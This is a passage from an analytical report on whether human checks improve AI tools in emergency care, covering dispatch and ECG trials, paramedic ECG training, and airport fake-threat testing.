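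The call-takers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training in the job. Between September 2018 and December 2019, a computer randomly showed or hid each alert. Call-takers were free to ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

The main analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests that the model had flagged. Call-takers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when the alert appeared and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when it stayed hidden. This difference could easily have been due to chance, as a rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of about seven. The alerts did not speed up recognition, which took call-takers an average of 1.7 minutes in both groups, about 20 seconds longer than the model. Call-takers gave instructions for chest compressions in 65% of the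 calls with alerts and 62% of those without, a difference that could also have been due to chance.

The trial had little room to find a benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a 10-point difference, the gap between the model and call-takers in their earlier research. But call-takers without alerts recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, so alerts could have added only 9.5 points even if call-takers had followed every one. Those without alerts had also seen them on other calls, and may have learned to listen for the same signs when no alert appeared.

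Across all 169,049 calls that the model processed, the comparison was less flattering to the call-takers.

| All calls processed | Call-takers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Alarms that were true | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The call-takers' figures include calls on which they saw an alert, so they don't measure how call-takers perform entirely without the tool. Based on these figures, the model found about 80 more arrests than the call-takers did but raised roughly 3,700 more false alarms. Fewer than one in five alerts was true, so call-takers had good reason to hesitate. They also had little to help them judge a particular alert because, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, the tool didn't explain how it reached its predictions.

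In the 318 calls with a correct alert, call-takers failed to recognise 22 arrests, so w was 6.9%. The model's sensitivity was 85%, so by the formula, call-taker and model together would catch more arrests than the model alone only if the call-taker caught more than about 39% of the arrests the model missed. Blomberg and colleagues did not report that share, so their trial shows that the alerts made little difference to call-takers, but not whether the call-takers improved on the model's sensitivity.

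Call-takers almost certainly had higher specificity than the AI tool. The researchers calculated that acting on every alert would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests in the trial, but would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra urgent dispatches for each additional arrest, which might be acceptable in a city with spare ambulances but not where patients are already waiting. The main analysis left out the false alerts, so it can't show whether displaying them led call-takers to send ambulances unnecessarily.

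Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have taught the call-takers more about the tool, and that a more specific model would help. The calculations above suggest that specificity matters more than training, because call-takers would have far less reason to ignore alerts if five in six were true instead of one in six.

### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review published in September 2026, found only one randomised trial among five studies of tools that help dispatchers send ambulances. That trial appears to be the one Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. They studied what happens when two or more patients are waiting and one ambulance becomes free.

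Dispatch nurses in two Swedish regions questioned the patients and judged that none needed an ambulance with lights and sirens. A program then used the nurses' notes and structured answers to estimate who was at greatest risk. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the dispatcher could see which patient the program had rated at greatest risk. The dispatcher discussed the program's choice with the nurses and could send the ambulance to a different patient.

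The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score, which an ambulance crew calculates from vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. Ties counted as correct. They also recorded the program's recommendations, so they could estimate the results if dispatchers had always followed them.

| Who chose | Correct choices |
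|---|---|
| Chance | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the tool | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the tool | 68.3% |
| The tool, followed every time | 72.2% |

Dispatchers using the tool sent the ambulance to the patient it recommended in 81% of 660 cases. They overruled it in the other 126 or so, and would have made about 26 more correct choices if they had always followed it. The human check therefore seems to have made the results worse than following the tool every time, though they were still better than those of dispatchers working without the tool.

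The program also labelled its recommendations as high or low confidence. High-confidence recommendations were correct in 78.5% of cases and low-confidence ones in 67.4%, but dispatchers followed them almost equally often (82% and 80%). If dispatchers had accepted every high-confidence recommendation and used their own judgement only for the rest, they would have been right about 71.8% of the time, almost as often as the tool. For a service that wants to keep people involved, this looks better than asking them to check everything.

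These findings are tentative. Spangler and colleagues added the full-compliance analysis after the trial, and even the main result was borderline (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). They warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs could make the main result statistically insignificant. They stopped the trial at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500 so that it could go into a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers also seem to have repeated the random assignment when it hid the tool's choice, which suggests that they wanted the tool's help.

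The early warning score is also an imperfect measure of who needs an ambulance. A dispatcher might reasonably choose a patient in severe pain over one with a slightly faster pulse, which would count as a mistake in the trial. Dispatchers with the tool also did better than those without it (69.6% against 63.0%) on a second measure, which combined the crew's findings, treatment, hospital admission and death.

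The trial lasted nearly four years, long enough to look for signs of learning or deskilling. Dispatchers' accuracy without the tool showed no trend (odds ratio 1.00 per month, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.01). This is weak evidence against deskilling, because the interval includes a 2% monthly fall in the odds of a correct choice, which would more than halve those odds over the trial.

### ECG alerts in emergency departments

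Hospital trials of AI that reads ECGs are closer to the paramedic's task. In the Taiwanese ARISE trial, a neural network alerted doctors when it detected a STEMI. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that the trial included 43,234 patients and had public funding and no declared conflicts of interest. For patients in the emergency department, the median time from arrival to the opening of the artery was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 without them.

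A saving of 14 minutes is worthwhile, but the trial's main analysis included only 137 patients with a STEMI, all at one hospital, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* (Choi, Seyam and colleagues, 2026). Fewer patients died of heart disease in the group with alerts, but the trial's authors caution that the alerts may not have been the reason.

The trial also reported that 99.9% of the patients the network cleared did not have a STEMI. That figure is not very informative because STEMIs were so rare. MDedge's report on the conference presentation gives 145 among 43,994 patients, so the figure would have been 99.7% even if the network had cleared everyone.

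ARISE compared doctors who received alerts with doctors who did not. It had no group in which an alert called out the heart attack team without a doctor's review, so it can't show whether that review prevented more harm from false alarms than it caused through delays and wrongly rejected alerts.

A study from Busan, South Korea, came closer to measuring doctors and an ECG program separately. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed doctors the program's output on alternate days. On the other days the program ran without the doctors seeing its output, and the researchers compared its answers with the doctors' on 118 tracings, 60 of which showed a STEMI according to experts. The program found 58 of the 60 STEMIs, and the doctors found 41. The program wrongly reported a STEMI on 14 of the other 58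 tracings, and the doctors on nine.

In that sample, a doctor could have improved on the program by catching some of its false alarms, but only if they also accepted nearly all of its correct ones. The researchers didn't report how accurately doctors read the ECGs when they could see the program's answer. They found that doctors opened arteries after an average of 40 minutes on days with AI, compared with 47 minutes on days without it.

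The study's design makes that gain uncertain. It did not assign days at random, and patients on AI days had fewer other illnesses but more urgent conditions. The reference diagnosis came from people reading ECGs, not from X-ray images of the arteries. The paper also describes the expert panel in two ways, and its significance tests don't match its counts. Based on those counts, the program's lead in sensitivity is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its five extra false alarms could be. The rate of deaths in hospital was almost the same on days with and without AI.

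### Neural networks that look for blocked arteries

Queen of Hearts, a neural network sold by the Slovak company Powerful Medical, has the most striking accuracy figures. Its developers trained it to detect OMI, and it found far more blocked arteries than the STEMI criteria did in the test of 2,222 patients described earlier.

Choi and colleagues report in their review that the network had a sensitivity of 92%, compared with 71% for standard care, in 1,032 American patients for whom staff had called out the heart attack team. It would also have cut false activations from 41.8% of all call-outs to 7.9%. The researchers who tested it used stored tracings, so it did not affect any patient's treatment.

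The sensitivity of 71% apparently describes how well staff read the first ECG. They had called out the team for every patient in the study, so they had not finally missed any of these heart attacks. Heart attacks for which nobody called the team were not in the data, so a study of call-outs can't measure the sensitivity of the people who make them. Cooper, Genova and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* about their own 304 patients in Houston, all of whom had also triggered a call-out.

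*Artificial Intelligence Driven Prehospital ECG Interpretation* (Baker, Karim and colleagues, 2024) is a smaller study in which paramedics made the original decisions. They intended to call out the team for all 117 patients, of whom 48 had a blocked artery. The network flagged all 48 but also wrongly flagged 29 others. The STEMI criteria missed six blocked arteries and wrongly flagged 38 patients. The published figures imply that the older software in the monitor missed three and wrongly flagged 43. The network would therefore have prevented 40 of the 69 call-outs for patients without a blocked artery. The STEMI criteria would have prevented 31, a difference that could have been due to chance.

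In all these studies, a person first decides that the patient is having a heart attack and the network then checks that decision, which reverses the usual roles. The table shows what would have happened if a service had let the network cancel any call-out it disagreed with. It also includes the largest American study of this network, *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Sharkey, Herman and colleagues, 2026).

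| Study | Unnecessary call-outs cancelled | Necessary call-outs cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | 40 of 69 | 0 of 48 |
| Cooper and colleagues | 86 of 118 | 20 of 186 |
| The 1,032 American patients | about 349 of 431 | about 48 of 601 |
| Sharkey and colleagues | 106 of 133 | 128 of 2,076 |

If a missed heart attack is ten times as bad as an unnecessary call-out, cancelling these call-outs would have done more harm than good in every study except the smallest. In the study by Sharkey and colleagues, the network would have cancelled more necessary call-outs than unnecessary ones, partly because the hospitals made so few unnecessary ones. Only 5% of patients had neither heart damage nor a blocked or narrowed artery that could explain their symptoms. That share would have been higher if the researchers had included call-outs that a cardiologist cancelled before the X-ray examination.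 The table also leaves out 314 patients with heart damage but no such artery, because doctors can seldom identify them without that examination.

A disagreement could instead prompt a second ECG or a call to a specialist, which would avoid some of the harm. The benefit of a call would depend largely on how well the specialist recognised the network's mistakes. Sharkey, an experienced cardiologist, reread the 128 tracings on which the network had missed a heart attack and found a pattern that justified calling out the team in 81 (63%).

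This is one of the few available estimates of c, and it is probably too high for ordinary practice, because Sharkey was reviewing cases already known to be misses and a paramedic would catch fewer. Even with c at 63%, the break-even w is about 4%, so the cardiologist's check would lower sensitivity if it rejected more than one in 25 of the network's correct alarms.

The network made more errors in some groups of patients than in others. It detected only 20 of 35 heart attacks (57%) in patients with left bundle branch block. Crews could learn to distrust a negative result in these patients more easily than they could learn to spot every kind of error. In the Houston study, the network correctly rejected only nine of the 16 false activations among patients whose hearts had recently stopped and been restarted, perhaps because resuscitation itself alters the ECG.

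### Who tested the network, and on whom?

Several people with a financial interest in Queen of Hearts co-wrote these studies. Robert Herman, who led the study of 1,032 patients, co-founded Powerful Medical and is its chief medical officer. He also co-wrote the study by Sharkey and colleagues, which the American College of Cardiology Foundation funded with a grant. According to that paper's disclosures, Stephen Smith and Pendell Meyers advise the company and hold stock options. Both men also co-wrote the study of ambulance crews' intended call-outs. In Houston, the company ran the network on the tracings without knowing the patients' diagnoses. Two of the Houston researchers also worked on the 1,032-patient study, so the two studies may share some patients.

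These interests are a reason to want independent trials, though they don't make the results wrong. All four studies in the table were also retrospective, and the hospitals differed in how they decided which patients to call the team out for. These differences probably explain much of the variation in the network's results.

Patients who weren't selected for a call-out give a better idea of how such tools would work in an ambulance. A review by Choi and colleagues describes research by Al-Zaiti and colleagues, who used a different program, also trained on examples, to read ambulance ECGs from people with chest pain. In 3,287 patients at two new sites, the program ranked a patient with a blocked artery above one without 87% of the time, compared with 80% for clinicians and 75% for commercial software. It put 69% of patients in a low-risk group and, according to the review, had a false-negative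 rate of 1.3%. The review doesn't report how clinicians would have done with the program's help.

A negative result is less reliable in patients who are already at high risk. The review cites a study of people with a suspected serious heart attack but no ST elevation. Only 57% of those the network cleared on the first ECG had no blocked artery, so a paramedic who trusted that result would be wrong more than four times in ten. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction*, a meta-analysis, found that such tools detected STEMI well but heart attacks without ST elevation less well.

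Even specialists might worsen the Queen of Hearts network's results on difficult ECGs. *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Zimmerli, Dupre and colleagues, 2026) covers 33 ECGs that had puzzled emergency doctors in Lausanne. The network found all 13 blocked or nearly blocked arteries, while two cardiologists found eight each and a third found 11. The network correctly ruled out such a blockage in 12 of the other 20 patients, and the cardiologists did so in 10 to 14.

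In one case the network correctly reported a blocked side branch, but none of the cardiologists would have called out the team. If any of them had overruled the network, the patient would have waited. However, the cardiologists saw only the tracing, without the patient's symptoms, and nobody asked them to reconsider in light of the network's answer. Because the sample included only 13 blocked arteries, the network's true sensitivity on such tracings could be as low as 75%.

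### What researchers have measured, and what a service could measure

To know whether a human check helps, a service needs results for the person alone, the tool alone and the two together. Few studies report all three.

| Study and measure | Person alone | Tool alone | Person with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen: arrests recognised, among those the model flagged | 90.5% | 100%, by selection | 93.1% |
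| Sweden: correct choice of patient | 62.5% | 72.2% | 68.3% |
| Taiwan: median minutes to opening the artery | 96 | not tested | 82 |
| Busan: STEMIs recognised | 68.3% | 96.7% | not reported |
| Lausanne: blocked arteries recognised | 62%, 85% and 62% | 100% | not tested |

In both Copenhagen and Sweden, people with the tool did better than people alone, though not clearly so in Copenhagen. On the chosen measure, people with the tool did worse than the tool would have done by itself. In Copenhagen, that measure covers only the tool's correct alarms, so it leaves out the thousands of false alarms that call-takers rejected. The Swedish comparison is fairer because every case required a choice, and either the person or the tool could be wrong.

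None of these studies tested paramedics reading an ECG with a neural network's answer beside it. The activation studies report only the network's answers, for patients whom people had already selected. The older experiments with wrong printouts tested people who could see an ECG program's answer, but the printouts were not wrong at the rate they would be on an ordinary shift.

An ambulance service could obtain the missing figures without a randomised trial. Its monitors would store the software's answer and the crew's final decision, and hospitals would report each patient's diagnosis, including for patients whom both the crew and the software had cleared. At the Los Angeles rates, the software misses one STEMI in about every 950 recordings, so an English trust that records 19,000 ECGs a month would collect 100 misses in five months, along with about 1,300 correct alarms.

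That would be enough to estimate c to within about 10 percentage points and w to within about one. The Los Angeles software found 92.8% of STEMIs. If a crew caught 40% of its misses, the check would break even at a w of about 3%. If a new network missed half as many STEMIs, the trust would need ten months to collect the same number of misses, and the break-even w would fall to about 1.5%.

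## What training keeps a rarely used skill alive?

Paramedics see too few heart attacks on ordinary shifts to get better at telling the software's mistakes from its good advice, but they can practice on stored ECG tracings. Reading ten a week would show a paramedic more heart attacks in a year than 25 years of work at the Los Angeles rate. Trials in other groups suggest that short, spaced practice with answers works better than a single course, but nobody seems to have followed paramedics for a year or more to see whether it maintains their skill at reading ECGs.

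### What English paramedics get now

Students and newly qualified paramedics told HSSIB that their three-year degrees included between a few hours and two days on ECGs. Many universities said they taught ECGs every year at increasing difficulty, so some students may have undercounted. Students spend up to half the degree on placement, usually with ambulance crews. They may see few complex tracings there, and their supervisors' own ECG training varies. Some supervisors told students that teaching was the university's job, while some universities taught little about ECGs and relied on the supervisors.

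No national rule governs whether, how or to what standard universities and ambulance services should assess ECG skills. Some universities held no formal examination. Those that held one usually applied the ordinary degree pass mark of 40% and allowed several attempts.

Qualified paramedics mostly get two training days a year. These days also have to cover subjects such as manual handling, sepsis, maternity and mental health, so ECGs are sometimes left out. The College of Paramedics, the profession's UK body, told HSSIB that training was "the first thing to go" when demand was high. Some paramedics' training fell on their rostered days off.

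Ambulance services do not formally check ECG competence, partly because they don't know what they would do with the results. A paramedic who failed on complex tracings would need restrictions and retraining, and the service would lose someone who might be good at everything else. HSSIB visited only five of England's ten ambulance services and five universities, so it can't say how common each practice is.

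HSSIB recommended that the College and the regulator, the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), clarify what universities should teach and how they should assess it. Judging by the replies HSSIB received in September 2025, neither body can require much. The College had raised its recommended pass mark for ECG assessments to 75%, was considering a professional examination at registration, and planned to press for protected training time. But universities can ignore its guidance, and only about 44% of them hold its endorsement. The HCPC can refuse to approve a course, but it replied that three of the four points in the recommendation lay outside its direct powers, including the level of competence and the minimum amount of teaching. Its standards do not mention ECGs, and it expects to review those for paramedics in 2027–28.

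If one tracing in five on a test shows a STEMI, a student who answers "no STEMI" every time scores 80%, which clears a 75% pass mark without identifying a single STEMI. A useful test would score the STEMI tracings separately from the others and would include lateral STEMIs like the one that half the Ohio paramedics missed.

### Little and often

Psychologists have found that people remember something longer if they have to recall it after they have begun to forget it. Rereading the material feels easier but is less effective. This is the argument for spaced retrieval, in which people answer questions at intervals instead of sitting through one long lesson.

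In a 2009 study by Douglas Larsen, Andrew Butler and Henry Roediger, trainee doctors in paediatrics and emergency medicine attended a teaching session on two neurological conditions. Each trainee then took repeated short tests on one condition and reread a summary of the other. More than six months later, they scored 39% on the condition they had been tested on and 26% on the one they had reread. Testing helped, but the trainees had still lost most of what they had learned, which suggests that the practice has to continue.

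Resuscitation training shows a similar pattern. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, a 2026 review, found that people who trained in spaced sessions kept their skills better than people who trained once. Many of the studies followed people for only a short time, and several had a moderate to high risk of bias. Chest compressions are also a physical skill, so the finding may not carry over to reading ECGs. In *Evaluating the effect of instruction and practice schedule*, Monteiro, Melvin and colleagues (2017) warn that the general evidence for spacing comes from simple material such as word pairs. That evidence may not apply to ECGs either, because they are far more complicated.

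There is less evidence on ECGs themselves. *The acquisition and retention of ECG interpretation skills*, a randomised study, found that medical students' scores rose after a web tutorial. Scores rose more in two earlier courses that students could use for six weeks, going from 45% to 75.5% in one of them. But the courses used different material and scoring, so the extra time may not explain the larger gains.

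An ambulance service could act on this evidence without adding training hours. The paramedic in the West Midlands case had attended a one-hour refresher four months before the patient's death. Practising on tracings for five minutes a month would also take an hour over a year, with no more than a few weeks between sessions.

### Videos or textbooks?

*Teaching Acute Coronary Syndrome High-Risk ECG Interpretation and Clinical Decision-Making* (Turner, Fessele and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of short self-study on the kind of ECG that paramedics find hardest. In the trial, 71 German paramedics and 32 doctors had half an hour to study high-risk patterns, including signs of a blocked artery that fall outside the usual STEMI criteria. One group used nine short online videos and a podcast, and the other used two textbooks and four sets of guidance. Everyone took a test immediately before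 studying and another immediately after.

| Correct answers | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs, videos and podcast (45 people) | 55% | 65.5% | 10.5 points |
| ECGs, print (58 people) | 57% | 60% | 3 points |
| Written questions on decisions, videos and podcast | 45% | 68% | 23 points |
| Written questions on decisions, print | 47% | 63% | 16 points |

Chance would not readily explain the differences in gain (p = 0.02 for the ECGs and 0.03 for the decisions). They probably have more to do with the selection of material than with the use of video. The print group had full-length books with no chapters marked, and two of the guidance documents were in English. Several participants complained that they had to read whole chapters to answer one question. A four-page handout with good examples might have worked as well as the videos. Two of the researchers had also worked with one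 of the producers of the online material.

The researchers called the trial randomised, but people's groups depended on which tablet they sat down at. This is a minor flaw, since the tablets looked identical and the groups started with similar scores. It matters more that the researchers tested people straight after the lesson, so the trial can't show what they remembered a month later. The researchers also counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so some of the video group's gain may have come from being more willing to choose an answer, since 64% of them felt more confident about reading ECGs afterwards, compared with 35% of the print group.

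Half an hour of study improved both groups' scores, but they still often mistook conditions such as an inflamed lining around the heart or high blood potassium for heart attacks.

Of the 168 people who signed up, 58 dropped out at the last minute because of staff shortages at work, illness or travel problems. When a shift is short of staff, some paramedics miss a classroom session, but they can do a weekly exercise on a phone or tablet on another day.

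### Ten tracings a week

Suppose a paramedic reads ten stored tracings a week and spends a minute on each. That adds up to 520 tracings a year and takes just under nine hours. If 20% of the tracings show a STEMI, the paramedic reads 104 STEMIs a year, about as many as they would see in 28 years of work at the Los Angeles rate of 3.7 a year. If one STEMI in ten were lateral, the paramedic would see about ten lateral STEMIs a year instead of one every two or three years.

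A hundred positive cases are also enough for a fairly informative score. For a proportion p measured on n cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.80 and n = 100, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.04, or about 8 percentage points. A paramedic who recognises 80 of 100 STEMIs probably has a true recognition rate between 72% and 88% on similar tracings.

| Positive cases read | Time needed at ten tracings a week | Margin around a score of 80% |
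|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 3 months | 16 points |
| 100 | about 1 year | 8 points |
| 200 | about 2 years | 6 points |

A supervisor could therefore notice within a year that someone's score had fallen from 90% to 70%, which would be almost impossible from real calls. A fall from 85% to 80% would be too small to detect, because the margin of error on the difference between two yearly scores is about 11 points. The 416 tracings without a STEMI would give a more precise estimate of specificity, with a margin of error of about 2 points around a score of 95%.

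Nine hours of practice would be more than half the time paramedics now spend on annual training, which is two days of seven and a half hours. For a service with 1,000 paramedics, it would use about as many hours as five full-time posts. If the minute covers only the reading, and studying the answer takes another minute, the total time doubles. Paramedics told HSSIB that they already struggled to study in their own time after tiring shifts, so a service that wanted this practice done would have to pay for it. Crews now spend long periods queuing outside emergency departments, but they would have to fit any practice there around looking after a patient.

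Ten tracings a week is a guess. No trial has compared that number with five or 20 in paramedics, and part of the benefit may come from the first few.

### How many should show a heart attack?

Training courses often teach one diagnosis at a time, with several examples of each. Students then know what the next ECG will show and never have to choose between diagnoses, which is the hard part on a real call. In 2003 Rose Hatala, Lee Brooks and Geoffrey Norman compared this approach with practice on a mixture of diagnoses. On new ECGs, students who had done mixed practice got nearly half right, while those who had practised one diagnosis at a time got under a third.

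A good mixture also needs plenty of normal tracings. Expert radiologists seem to spot departures from a mental picture of normal instead of scanning an image systematically, according to *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example*. Building that picture takes many normal images with their harmless variations, which for a paramedic include early repolarisation. Radiologists interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* said that training sets contained many cancers but that hardly anyone had taught them to read normal cases.

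The share of abnormal cases in training also changes how readily people judge a case abnormal. In 2012 Martin Pusic and colleagues randomly assigned 100 trainee doctors to one of three sets of 50 ankle X-rays, of which 30%, 50% or 70% were abnormal. All the trainees then took the same test.

| Abnormal X-rays in practice | Sensitivity on the test | Specificity on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 83% |
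| 50% | 63% | 70% |
| 70% | 69% | 66% |

Overall accuracy did not differ clearly between the groups. The main change in those who had practised on more injuries was that they reported injuries more readily. Laboratory experiments on luggage screening gave mixed results. In one, volunteers who had trained only on bags with weapons later found more unfamiliar weapons but also raised more false alarms. In another, all the volunteers trained on the same number of weapons, and the proportion of practice bags that contained weapons made no difference to how many they later found.

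The signal detection model used earlier suggests what this could do on the road. The same reader can achieve 90% sensitivity with 95% specificity and treats a missed STEMI as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The best policy for this reader is to call a STEMI whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 0.4 if the prevalence is 20%, or 4.9 if it is 2%.

| 1,000 ambulance patients, 20 with a STEMI | Threshold suited to practice (20%) | Threshold suited to the road (2%) |
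|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96% | 82% |
| STEMIs found | 19 | 16 |
| Specificity | 87% | 98% |
| False alarms | 123 | 22 |

A paramedic who used the practice threshold in the ambulance would find about three more STEMIs per 1,000 patients and raise about 100 more false alarms. Paramedics would probably adjust at least partly, since the prevalence effect makes them more likely to answer "no" once they are back among ordinary patients. Some over-calling might even offset that effect. But a service that introduced weekly practice should monitor its false activations, because it could easily mistake a rise for better detection.

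A realistic practice set, with 2% of tracings positive, would contain only about ten STEMIs in 520, too few to learn from or to score. Rather than make the set realistic, trainers could ask paramedics to rate how certain they are of a STEMI on each tracing. A trainer could then tell whether someone had become better at distinguishing STEMIs from other tracings or just more willing to call one. It would also help to tell paramedics that heart attacks are about ten times as common in the exercise as on their shifts.

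### What tracings on a screen can't teach

In a simulation, paramedics read the tracing as part of a whole call, which they can't do with stored tracings alone. They also have to place the electrodes, enter the age and sex, deal with a shivering patient and talk to a doubtful cardiologist. A systematic review that Turner and colleagues cite found that simulation can help clinicians acquire and retain skills, though the studies varied in quality.

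University simulations may fall short in ways that are easy to fix. HSSIB found that students often read the tracing on a screen, whereas crews read it on paper, where it can look different. The manikins for practising electrode placement usually had standard proportions, so students did not learn how to place electrodes on a patient whose ribs they could not count. A full simulation occupies several people for each case, so it can't provide a hundred STEMIs a year. It makes more sense to use simulation a few times a year for the parts of the task that need a patient, and to practise reading on stored tracings.

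Crews also need feedback, which hospitals could provide by telling them what was wrong with their patients. Surveys differ on how often this happens. In *Prevalence, predictors and outcomes of self-reported feedback for EMS professionals*, 71.9% of 299 UK ambulance staff had received some kind of feedback in the previous 30 days. *Missed opportunities of feedback for emergency ambulance staff* reports that 100 of the participants kept a diary and recorded 374 occasions in under six months when they had wanted feedback and got none. People who volunteer for a study of feedback probably seek it out more than their colleagues do. In *Prehospital Stroke Care, Paramedic Training Needs, and Hospital-Directed Feedback in Lithuania*, Melaika, Sveikata and colleagues (2022) surveyed 161 Lithuanian paramedics about suspected strokes and found that 6% regularly received formal feedback and 34% received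 none. Crews who get so little feedback would be poorly prepared to check a stroke headset.

Wilson, Janes and colleagues (2023) report in *Feedback for Emergency Ambulance Staff* that earlier research suggests feedback improves ambulance care, although how it does so is less clear. Feedback on ECGs can correct a paramedic's sense of how often a borderline tracing in a real patient turns out to matter, which practice tracings cannot do. But it can't replace practice, because even perfect reporting would bring only three or four confirmed STEMIs a year. Feedback also has to cover patients whom the crew cleared, because a hospital that reports only on the heart attacks that crews brought in will tell them mostly about their successes.

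HSSIB heard that data protection and cost discouraged hospitals from sharing outcomes, but one ambulance trust had a data-sharing agreement covering a whole region. The law therefore seems less of an obstacle than many services assume.

### Practising the check itself

Most of the universities that HSSIB visited did not teach students how to use the monitor's auto-interpretation. They sensibly taught the ECG as one part of a wider assessment, but new paramedics then have to learn from colleagues what the printout means and when it tends to be wrong.

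Gastroenterologists already have a training curriculum for AI, which the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy issued as *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025). It recommends that doctors be competent in ordinary endoscopy before they use AI, learn how the tools work and fail, and know about automation bias and under-reliance. It also recommends that clinics track measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce a tool, and consider withdrawing it if results get worse.

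At least 90% of the experts who voted agreed with each statement, but the evidence behind that consensus is slight. Mori and colleagues found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence in the usual way, and made no recommendation on whether trainees should have AI from the start. They also wrote that there was no established way to eliminate the biases, and that nobody had studied training for human-machine interaction, in endoscopy or elsewhere. Teaching people about the biases may not be enough, since doctors with 20 hours of AI-literacy training still followed planted errors.

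Older research on industrial automation has tested whether people check a program more carefully after seeing it make mistakes in training. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey taught engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system with help from a program that diagnosed faults. During training, some students saw the program make wrong diagnoses, while others were only told it could be wrong. Those who had seen its mistakes later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, though still not completely.

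For ECGs, a service could build this into the weekly tracings. The paramedic would record a reading before seeing the software's output, then give a final answer after seeing it, and finally learn the confirmed diagnosis. The delay from answering first matters little in an exercise, unlike on a live call, and the first answer helps separate two problems. A paramedic who misreads the tracing from the start needs more ECG teaching, while one who reads it correctly and then switches to the software's wrong answer needs practice at holding to a sound reading or seeking a second opinion.

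The software outputs used in training should include both misses and false alarms. If the software's answer appeared in half of the weeks and was wrong for one tracing in ten, a paramedic would meet about five planted misses and 21 planted false alarms over a year. At the Los Angeles rates, it would take nearly 20 years to meet five misses on the road. The planted errors should resemble those the service's own software makes, such as calling artefact a STEMI or missing a slight ST rise, and trainers would have to replace them after a software update.

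Five misses are too few to judge one paramedic, but 200 paramedics would encounter 1,000 in total. Their combined results would show which kinds of error people overlook most often.

Planted errors could also do harm. The software would be wrong about seven times as often in the exercise as it was about STEMI in Los Angeles, and paramedics might learn to distrust it. A paramedic who rejected every output would catch every planted error. The score must therefore also count the correct alarms that the paramedic overruled, because overruling only about 3% of them can cancel the benefit of the check. Nobody has tested such a programme on paramedics. *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training* (Lei, Marlicz and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for endoscopists, with simulated cases in which the doctor and the AI disagree, but it is a letter and not a trial.

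In the other half of the weeks, the software's answer would stay hidden throughout. Mori and colleagues suggest that clinics might need a "washout" period without AI to see how AI has affected their doctors. Paramedics see so few STEMIs that stored tracings would measure their unaided reading much better than a washout would, and the software could keep running in the ambulance.

### Fake threats at the airport

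Airport security has the same problem of rare targets, and airports have long dealt with it by inserting fake ones, a technique called threat image projection. As a bag passes through the X-ray machine, the system sometimes adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the picture again without it, in case the bag also holds a real threat. If the screener lets a bag with a fake image through, the system records a miss.

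Fake threats let screeners see threats more often, give them feedback and produce a score for each person. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system inserted a fake threat into 2.9% of bag images, and each screener was shown an average of 345 every six months.

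The researchers asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. They used reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. About 100 tests gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone's job, and reaching that took 214 tests on average. If paramedics differ from one another about as much as screeners do, testing them on ten tracings a week would show who might need help after a year, but it would take about two years to justify restricting anyone's practice.

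Screeners' scores on the fakes also predicted how well they detected real objects. Auditors tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners caught 79% of them. The odds of catching the auditor rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score.

There is weaker evidence that the fakes made screeners better. Their average score rose over the four years, but they may have come to recognise the images, since the library held about 1,000 and the airport replaced as few as a tenth of them each year. The study also had no comparison group working without fakes, and it could not count false alarms. An ambulance service would need to renew its tracings often so that paramedics don't come to recognise them, and score the normal ones as well so that it can count false alarms.

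Results are useful only if someone collects them. In 2016 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that American airports had not sent complete results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. The missing data limited the use of the results in training.

Copying the method on live patients would be dangerous. An airport screener can hold a suitcase and look again, but a false STEMI on a real patient's monitor could send the ambulance to the wrong hospital or call out a heart attack team before anyone revealed the test. Showing a false "normal" during a real heart attack would be indefensible. Even a test that the monitor cancelled within seconds would distract the paramedic during the ten minutes allowed for recording and reading the ECG, and the fake tracing might end up in the patient's record.

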